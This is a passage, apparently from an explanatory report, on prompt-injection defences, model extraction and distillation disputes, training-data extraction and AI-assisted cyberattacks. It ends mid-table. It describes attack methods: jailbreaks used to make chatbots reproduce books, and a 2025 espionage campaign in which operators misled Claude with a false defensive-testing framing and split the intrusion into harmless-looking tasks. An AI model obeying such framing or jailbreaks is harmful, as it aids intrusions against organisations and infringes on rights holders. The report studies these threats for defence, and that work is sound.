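One way to defend an agent is to make its model less likely to obey planted text. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks a developer's rules above a user's requests and both above text from third parties. This should make Mara's assistant less likely to act on the white paragraph. But the ranking is, in Rijo's words, "a preference", and doesn't strictly separate trusted text from untrusted text.

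Training on more attacks doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which this training made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

Success rates for prompt injection vary widely in laboratory tests. In StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark with 3,168 trials on two web agents, indirect injections succeeded between 41.67% and 68.16% of the time, and direct ones more than 79% of the time. In one test, changing only a product's picture raised the agent's rate of choosing that product from 10% to 76.67%. In a Meta benchmark, simple injections written by people partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases. Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% against its browser agent in November 2025, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

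These numbers measure different things. Meta's 86% includes agents that started to follow an instruction but never finished. In StakeBench, an attack could succeed even if the shopper got an acceptable recommendation and only a rival seller was harmed. Zscaler's four out of 26 counts models rather than attempts. The spread does show that resistance depends heavily on the product and the test, so a single percentage for "AI agents" means very little.

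Developers also use filters that look for injections before the model reads them. Willison argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", since an attacker needs only one that works. He is right about an attacker who wants one company's contracts and can practise on their own copy of the product until an attack gets through, because the filter only delays them. But the same filter can make a scam unprofitable. The hypothetical prompt injection scam from the discussion of profit cost $50 and took in $200. If a filter stopped 99% of its successes, the scam would take in $2 and lose $48.

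### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The other kind of defence assumes that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and restricts what happens next. Underhill recommends that software enforce these restrictions independently of the model, so that no wording can override them.

Narrow permissions are the simplest form of this defence. If Mara's assistant only summarises mail, it doesn't need to search her files, and the application can refuse any request to search them, whatever the model writes. Cline's agent had to sort bug reports, so it didn't need abilities that could be used to reach the credentials for publishing software.

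One defense is to have a person confirm an agent's actions. Banker recommends human approval for every payment by an agent, and LayerX wants AI browsers to ask before they read from accounts where the user is logged in. But people may stop reading the requests. If a user approves 40 actions a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, she will click "yes" for about 250 working days before she sees one she should refuse. Confirmation works better when it is rare and when the application, not the model, displays the exact recipient and amount.

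A more ambitious approach separates control from data. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules, such as one that forbids sending a confidential file to an outsider.

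For Mara's request, the program would fetch the morning's mail, have the second model summarise it and display the result. The white paragraph can't add a file search to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received that text. This is close to how the database's blank works, because the structure is fixed before the untrusted text arrives.

The second model could still write a false summary. Because it reads 30 emails at once, the hostile email could also make it copy a secret from another email into an image's web address. The application has to block external images or apply a rule to them as well.

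On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank transfers, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee that its security rules held, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The value of the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write. CaMeL is also poorly suited to tasks where the plan has to come from the untrusted text. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to fix whatever a stranger's bug report describes, the stranger's words are supposed to determine what the agent does.

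### Can anyone fix it?

People who say that prompt injection cannot be fixed usually mean that it cannot be fixed in the model. They have a good argument, because instructions and data reach the model in the same form, and researchers still break the leading products four years after the problem was discovered. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) concedes on behalf of Google's security team that this isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Still, nobody has proved that a model can't learn to distinguish instructions from data reliably. There is currently no way to guarantee that a particular model has learned to do so.

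The claim that good design can contain prompt injection doesn't require a guarantee that the model will never be deceived. Companies employ people who sometimes fall for phishing, and they limit what one deceived employee can do. The case for containment is strong when an agent has a narrow job. If an agent that sorts bug reports can only attach labels, the worst a malicious report can make it do is attach the wrong ones.

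It is much weaker for the general assistants that companies now sell. These assistants appeal to customers because they read anything, have access to everything in the user's accounts and act without supervision, which nearly matches Willison's three conditions. A designer can remove one of them, but the product does less, and customers may prefer a rival product that does more. Claude for Chrome already has a setting called "Act without asking". Constantin reports that Manifold Security raised its rating of the forged-click flaw from high to critical with that setting on, because the assistant would then read the user's mail silently.

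## Copying models and extracting training data

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal whatever an assistant has access to at the time, such as a contract in a user's files. Other attackers want the model itself or its training data.

### Four kinds of loss

Headlines about "stolen" AI can refer to at least four things. Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot.

In weight theft, an intruder breaks into the company's computers and copies the model's parameters, also called weights. The intruder then has the model itself and can run it without the company's filters or monitoring.

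In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses its answers to work out its weights or to build a substitute that behaves the same way. The copy may be partial, and its quality can vary widely.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This improves the model, at least on the subjects the answers covered. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes begin when the stronger model belongs to a rival that forbids this.

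In training data extraction, an attacker gets a chatbot to reproduce text it was trained on, but does not obtain a copy of the model. Membership inference yields even less, only a guess at whether a particular record was in the training data.

Extraction and distillation overlap, because training a substitute on a model's answers is a form of distillation. They differ mainly in aim, since an extractor wants to reproduce the target and a distiller wants to improve a different model.

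Stealing a model's weights requires no machine learning and sometimes no break-in. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, although Meta had offered them only to approved researchers.

### Solving for the weights

The spam filter from the opening section scores an email by adding up one weight per word. Suppose an attacker can see its scores but not its weights. An email containing only "prize" scores 2.0, so "prize" has a weight of 2.0. An email with "prize" and "click" scores 3.5, so "click" has a weight of 1.5. One with "click" and "meeting" scores 0.9, so "meeting" has a weight of −0.6.

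A linear model with n weights computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and each query gives the attacker one equation in which only the weights are unknown. After n independent queries there are as many equations as unknowns, and the solution is w = X⁻¹y, where each row of X is a query and y is now the list of scores. "Independent" means that the attacker couldn't have calculated any of the scores from the others. For example, after testing "prize" and "click" separately, the attacker would learn nothing from an email with both. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's scoring model in 2019 could also see its scores.

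This method doesn't scale to a full language model. Nonlinear steps connect its layers, so the equations are no longer linear, and different sets of weights can produce identical answers. A chatbot also returns words instead of scores. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, roughly enough to store one weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, the attacker would therefore need about 100 billion tokens of output, which would cost $1 million at $10 per million tokens. The real minimum is much higher because most words in a text are predictable and carry little information. A rich attacker might still pay, but nobody has a practical way to recover all the weights from the answers.

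The last layer is an exception, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered it from commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The layer is a linear map from h internal numbers to a score for every token in the vocabulary. If h is 2,048 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each list of 50,000 scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. After the first 2,048 lists an attacker collects, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore work out h, and can use the patterns to recover the layer's weights up to a change of coordinates. The companies didn't provide full lists of scores, but customers could raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the most likely tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the lists.

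"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the last layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for under $20 and confirmed that their hidden dimensions (the width of their internal vectors) were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. It also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to hinder the attack. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, so the attack mainly exposed a design detail that the companies had kept secret.

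### How good is the copy?

Much of the research on model extraction studies how to copy a model's behaviour rather than its weights. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers that present such attacks and examined the 47 that target image classifiers. They concluded that readers can rarely tell which attacks work best.

Part of the problem is how papers measure success, since no single measure appears in all 47. Accuracy is the share of pictures that the copy labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, including the target's mistakes. If the target and the copy are both 80% accurate, fidelity is 100% when they give the same wrong labels to the same pictures, but only 60% when they never get the same picture wrong. Reporting only the copy's accuracy hides this difference.

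The attacker's starting point can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Many attackers build the copy from a model already trained on a large collection of pictures. If that model could reach, say, 75% accuracy without using the target, a copy that reaches 80% gained only 5 percentage points from the attack. Yet 29 of the 47 papers don't report whether the copy was trained from scratch.

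Most of the targets are easy. All but two of the papers used standard collections of tiny pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, or animals and vehicles. One attack that queries the target with random noise works on the digits but fails on the animals and vehicles. Most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and attacks without any real pictures usually needed millions. Many deployed systems allow outsiders far fewer queries or none, and one monitoring defence can cut off a suspicious customer after about 100 queries. Assumptions about what the attacker knows also vary so much between papers that the largest group of comparable attacks contains at most 11.

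Some of these choices make the threat look smaller than it is. Oliynyk and colleagues point to an experiment in which an attacker who wanted only some of the target model's abilities got a better copy for the same number of queries. Few papers test this kind of partial copying, although it is close to what a distiller wants.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models, which it doesn't sell access to in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges (a request and its answer) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes another accusation in June, this time against Alibaba, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added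 more accusations in September. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation that month.

| Accuser and month | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek | over 16 million | about 24,000 |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | over 25,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
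| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 |
| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot | 16,000 prompts in two days | 4,000, later 15,000 |

Adding up these rows would be a mistake because the two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods (22 April to 5 June and May to July), and one account figure is a six-week total while another is a peak. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was connected, and it linked only a "core cluster" to Moonshot. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to Claude and mix distillation requests with those of other customers.

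The number of exchanges doesn't prove distillation either, since a firm whose 500 employees each send ten requests a day would reach DeepSeek's 150,000 in six working weeks. Anthropic relied on other signs, including shared payment methods, coordinated timing and prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. It reports that it used request metadata to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release.

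A model's reasoning is especially valuable as training material, so developers try to hide it. In the campaign that OpenAI described, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where they had the model write it out as plain text. They did not break the encryption or enter a database. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using nearly the same method on Claude.

Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the companies have not published their logs. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. The US government supports the accusers, and a joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese firms. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did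 not come out until that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they give is still too early.

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported on the accusation. In June, Alibaba did not respond to the state-run newspaper Global Times. In the newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusers want to "kick away the ladder".

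It is also unclear how much the rivals gained. Anthropic says the harvested answers helped to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and that its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges. In an older experiment cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its style but remained much less accurate on facts. Models may learn more from written-out reasoning than from finished answers. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without the harvested material.

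### Theft, breach of terms or competition?

The best-supported charge is breach of terms. OpenAI and Anthropic say the campaigns broke their terms of service, and even the three US agencies call distillation itself legitimate. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic alleged that the laboratories had "violated corporate law", but the statement the article quotes mentions only breaches of the company's terms and regional restrictions.

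Some of the conduct would be a crime even if distillation itself is legal. According to Anthropic, the proxy services open accounts with stolen credit cards and use stolen login keys. The victims are the owners of the cards and keys. A laboratory that buys access from such a service may or may not know how the service got it.

The word "theft" is harder to justify. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google calls a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model "intellectual property theft". But a customer who pays for answers and trains on them has taken only what the seller offered, and the seller still has its model. The argument for theft is stronger when the material is hidden reasoning, because the company tried to keep it secret and the law can protect trade secrets.

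Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, calls the practice "competition", according to Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026). That fairly describes learning from a rival's product, but not using thousands of false identities to do it. The accusers have commercial interests too. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China, which would also hold back its competitors.

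Banning accounts will not end distillation attacks, because laboratories can also buy saved conversations from resellers without contacting the model themselves. Martindale (2026) calls this an "elusive vector" in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's output for a record to try to infer whether that record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learned that Mara's record was in the training data would know she has the disease. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so in the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's confidence is above a threshold. In a stronger version, which Grosse and colleagues also describe, the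 attacker trains similar "shadow" models on known data to learn how outputs differ between training records and other records.

Membership inference attacks worked well on small models, which are often trained on the same few thousand examples dozens of times. A large language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times, among trillions of other tokens, so a single document has little effect on the model. Membership is also harder to define for text. If a news article was not in the training data but ten articles quoting it were, the model was still trained on most of its sentences.

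In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. On models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings. Some earlier successes came from flawed tests, in which the texts outside the training data were newer than those in it, so an attack could score well just by recognising a text's date.

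Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried the more compute-intensive approach of training many comparison models. The attack beat guessing, but in practical settings it ranked a random member of the training data above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

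An attacker learns little about any one person from a weak attack. Suppose a test flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, for a score of 0.6, and 1% of the records an attacker checks are members. A flagged record then has only a 1.5% chance of being a member.

### Memorised books and private records

Extraction can succeed where membership inference fails, because the attacker needs only a few texts that the model has memorised, not a method that works on the average document. Models memorise text best when it appears many times in their training data, and popular books appear all over the web, whole or in quotations.

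Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984*. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models by giving them the opening of a book and repeatedly asking them to continue. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 also needed a jailbreak and stopped after 4%.

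These results matter for copyright but are poor evidence that chatbots routinely leak private training data. A famous novel occurs in the training data in thousands of fragments, while a private letter may occur only once. The researchers also already had the books, so they knew how each one began and could check the output. Someone looking for an unknown letter doesn't know how it begins and can't check whether the chatbot has invented a convincing fake, as it may do.

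Models sometimes reveal private details from their training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant, and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. Some contained real people's contact details, though these had come from the public web. This required a deliberate attack, so it doesn't support the claim that models routinely leak private details. The risk is probably higher when a company fine-tunes a model with many passes over a small set of internal emails, because membership inference worked under similar conditions.

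People's conversations can also leak without anyone extracting them from a model. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. If this account is right, the customers' data reached another company before anyone had trained a model on it.

### Copying and data extraction on the five levels

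Distillation is at level 4 because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report campaigns against their own models. The claims that particular laboratories were responsible rest largely on the accusers' word.

| Variant | Level | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in to take a leading language model's weights | 1 | A successful trial |
| Leaking weights that a developer shared with selected users | 4 | A measured loss traced to the leak |
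| Copying a spam filter's scoring model through queries | 3 | Traces of a real attacker doing so |
| Recovering one layer of a commercial language model | 3 | The same, against an interface that still allows it |
| Distilling a rival's language model without permission | 4 | A measured loss to the rival, traced to the harvested answers |
| Membership inference on a large language model | 2, with weak results | A reliable result on a product in use |
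| Extracting memorised books or contact details from a chatbot | 3 | Traces of an attacker using the method on real targets |

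## Cyberattacks and fraud carried out with AI

Criminals and spies also use AI to attack people and companies that may not use AI themselves. Published assessments of this threat changed sharply during 2026. In March, researchers who had studied criminal forums reported little disruption from AI. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different attackers and months, and partly different claims.

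### Four claims in one phrase

"AI-powered attack" can mean at least four things. Suppose a gang breaks into a furniture company and demands a ransom.

AI may have helped with a task that the attack did not depend on. For example, a gang member had a chatbot correct the English in a ransom note, but the attack would have gone ahead with the mistakes left in.

AI may have made the attack cheaper or faster. The gang used an agent to check 5,000 companies for outdated software overnight, a job that used to take its members a month.

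AI may have run the attack with little human direction. Someone typed in the company's name, and an agent found a weakness, got in and copied the files. A person still chose the victim, unlike in cases where an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack.

Finally, AI may have made a new kind of attack possible, one that the gang could not have carried out before at any price.

Each claim needs different evidence. A saved chat can prove that AI helped with a task. Showing that AI saved money or time requires a record of how much the same job took without it, and showing that an agent worked alone requires logs of who made each decision. The claims are also independent, since an agent could run a whole attack and still be slower than a skilled person. Counting all four together puts a ransom note written with AI in the same category as an attack an agent ran alone, which can lead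 to figures like the withdrawn claim that 80% of ransomware is AI-driven.

### Why uplift needs a comparison

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it:

U = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is the result with AI and Y₀ the result without it. The difficulty is that nobody can observe both for the same attacker at the same time.

Suppose a gang that uses AI breaks into 12 companies a month, and a rival gang that doesn't use it breaks into four. If the first gang would have broken into ten without AI, the uplift from AI is only two of the eight extra break-ins, and the other six reflect the gang's greater skill. Comparing the first gang with its own past can also mislead. If a serious flaw in popular software became public the month the gang started using AI, the flaw could explain some of the increase.

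Criminals also have tools that don't use AI. A beginner who has a chatbot write a fake login page gains little if a good one is for sale at $20. Saving time on one task can also make little difference to the whole crime. If a fraud takes 100 hours, ten of them spent writing code, and AI cuts those ten hours to one, the fraud still takes 91 hours.

A test in which an AI system attacks a network by itself measures only the outcome with AI. To measure uplift, the difference AI makes to what people can do, researchers could randomly assign people of similar skill to work with or without AI and compare the results. Even then, the findings would apply only to those people and tasks.

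### Criminal forums up to December 2025

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) looked for evidence of AI use in CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers, from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched for 13 terms and kept every matching thread started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Not all of the 97,895 threads they collected are about AI crime, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", and a single matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

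Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, of which 11 concerned AI. None of those 11 drew more than 100 threads in any month. However, 43.7% of threads on a set of boards devoted to AI fitted no topic.

Two people then analysed 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random from the topics. A language model selected the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding. Hughes and colleagues found that about a fifth of its selections were unrelated, and that the rest gave a misleading picture when read alone, because the model had gathered the few long and detailed discussions of AI coding. The model's selections made up 81% of the threads analysed, so the sample probably exaggerates how much criminals use AI for coding, which makes a finding of little disruption more convincing.

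The main finding was that AI had changed little. Forum users had adopted it mostly for tasks that were already commonly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and carrying out some romance scams. Skilled programmers used chatbots much as other programmers do, to check for errors and look up commands. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already met their needs.

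Hughes and colleagues also examined "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safety rules, the best known of which is WormGPT. The press and security companies had given these products a lot of attention. People on the forums mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future, and many reviewers found the products not very useful. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used them to learn hacking or build working tools.

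The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* adds that the safety rules on major chatbots were having a significant effect, although some users had gotten around them. The researchers' message to industry was "don't panic yet". They saw ordinary companies' adoption of poorly secured AI agents as a more urgent problem.

The study measures only what people write on the forums, and a criminal with a profitable method has reason to keep quiet about it. It doesn't cover state hackers or serious organised crime groups, which have more money and skill. Its data end in December 2025, four months before the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The study is good evidence that AI had not transformed low-level cybercrime by the end of 2025, but it can't show what happened in the autumn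 of 2026.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

One of the groups outside the study's scope had apparently used AI much more. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

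According to Anthropic, the operators chose the targets and built software around Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, searched for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and said a few of the intrusions succeeded.

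Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as server addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Without them, nobody outside the company and those it had informed could confirm the attacks, check who was behind them or find further victims. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

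The objection is a good reason to treat the account as one company's claim, but not evidence that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its monitoring works and its models are capable, but it was also admitting that spies had misused its product for real intrusions.

Even if every detail is right, the account supports only some of the four claims. It is evidence that an agent ran much of an attack, but not that the attack was of a new kind, since Hughes and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of the work as orchestrating "commodity open source tools". They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. The 80–90% figure doesn't measure uplift either. An agent that sends thousands of requests will do most of the work by almost any count, but the same group might have broken into just as many organisations without it.

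### From a warning to a marked rise

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

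The NCSC's warning of 3 November was still a forecast. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) lists the evidence that officials gave. Major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. These fixes protect everyone who installs the updates. They show that people were finding flaws faster, but not that criminals were using them.

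The NCSC also considered it highly likely that, by 2028, attackers would use AI-powered malware to hold part of Britain's critical infrastructure to ransom. The NCSC bases its assessments partly on classified intelligence (*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*), so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning behind this forecast.

On 24 November the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had hit several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects a language model to hacking tools. Developers originally made these frameworks for red teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The attackers ran them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which helps explain why the safety rules on major chatbots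 didn't stop them.

The most prominent framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further intrusion. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks targeted the Canadian government and a UK government department.

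The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked. It said the frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. Its account therefore supports the claim that AI made attacks cheaper and faster and, to some extent, the claim that agents ran them. It explicitly does not support the claim that AI made a new kind of attack possible.

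Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation. Victims may not yet have discovered or reported some attacks, and the NCSC's annual review, which accompanied the warning of 3 November, covers only the year to 31 August. Some of the rise in AI-assisted attacks may also have come from existing attackers changing tools. If there were 1,000 attacks in August, 50 of them with AI, and 1,000 in October, 400 of them with AI, then AI-assisted attacks would have risen eightfold while the total stayed the same. Estimating how much AI helps attackers from reports like the NCSC's would also require the total number of attacks and the share that succeeded.

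#### Breach reports in Japan and the FBI's warning

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is a rise from fewer than seven reports a day to about 52, far too large to be ordinary variation, but the figures don't show what caused it.

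Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but investigators can't confirm this by counting breach reports. A report to a regulator mainly shows that someone got access to data, and the victim may not know which tools the intruder used. One break-in at a supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports. To attribute the rise to AI, investigators would have to examine a sample of the breaches for traces of AI agents, such as the rapid, exhaustive searching that the NCSC describes.

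By contrast, the FBI attributed particular activity to AI in its warning of 5 December, but didn't provide a total. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Attackers who target a power company may not get into its network, and those who get into its office network may still be unable to cut off the power. The warning supports the NCSC's finding that attackers were using AI in real attacks that autumn, but it doesn't show how much damage they did, or how much less they would have done without AI.

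### The hardest test network

On 1 December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described a further change, this time in what models can do. The publication followed a test by the AI Security Institute, which builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs models to break into them.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated intrusion and one of the AI Security Institute's earlier cyber ranges. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range that is harder than the earlier ones, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It simulates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building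 it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

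GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No person helped the models. They tested their own hypotheses about the network and built or repaired tools as needed, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until the following year.

The result shows that a model can run a long attack on a well-secured network by itself, and 12 successes in 12 attempts are unlikely to be luck. But all 12 attempts were on the same network, so they measure how reliably the model can defeat that network and don't show what share of company networks it could defeat.

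Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, and no security staff were watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders matters because, according to the NCSC, the frameworks that attackers currently use are noisy and easy to detect. A security team would also have 15 hours to notice an agent that takes that long. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models on networks with active defenders.

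The AI Security Institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about the models' abilities, since better tools or instructions might let the models do more. But the 100% success rate may not be a minimum for attacks on real companies, where defenders may intervene.

The test also had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift. A skilled team of human testers might also have got in every time. The model's advantage would then be its price, which would probably be the most alarming part of the comparison. At an assumed $100 an hour, $168 buys less than two hours of a specialist's time.

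#### New flaws and new kinds of attack

Models can also find flaws that nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found one in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages, and wrote a working exploit for it. The browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains such attacks, was turned off for the test. An attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past it and take over the browser completely.

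The browser flaw was new, but it allowed a familiar kind of attack, since attackers have exploited errors that corrupt a program's memory for decades. It still matters in practice, because an organisation can't install a fix for a flaw that the software maker doesn't know about. The NCSC's reassurance that attackers were using only known weaknesses applies to the incidents it saw that autumn, so it doesn't establish the limits of what the newest models can do.

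### Faked voices and faces

The best candidate for a new kind of attack is impersonation with fake video and audio, which involves no hacking. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, supposedly from the company's finance chief in the UK, about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million). Everyone else on the call was fake, and Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

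Criminals have long impersonated bosses, but staging a meeting with several familiar colleagues would previously have been impractical. The case is also unusually good evidence of uplift, because the employee doubted the written message and paid only after the call. This suggests that the same fraudsters would have failed without the call. The $77 million fraud against the Chinese tax office also used deepfakes, but to fool a facial recognition system rather than a person.

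Official statistics don't show how common deepfake fraud is. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* records $16.6 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. About $2.8 billion of this came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. The report groups losses by type of scam rather than by the technology used, and most business email compromise needs only a convincing email. The $2.8 billion isn't an upper limit on losses from deepfakes, since many victims never report a fraud, and fake voices and faces also appear in romance and investment scams.

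### AI-assisted attacks on the five levels

| Claim | Level | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|
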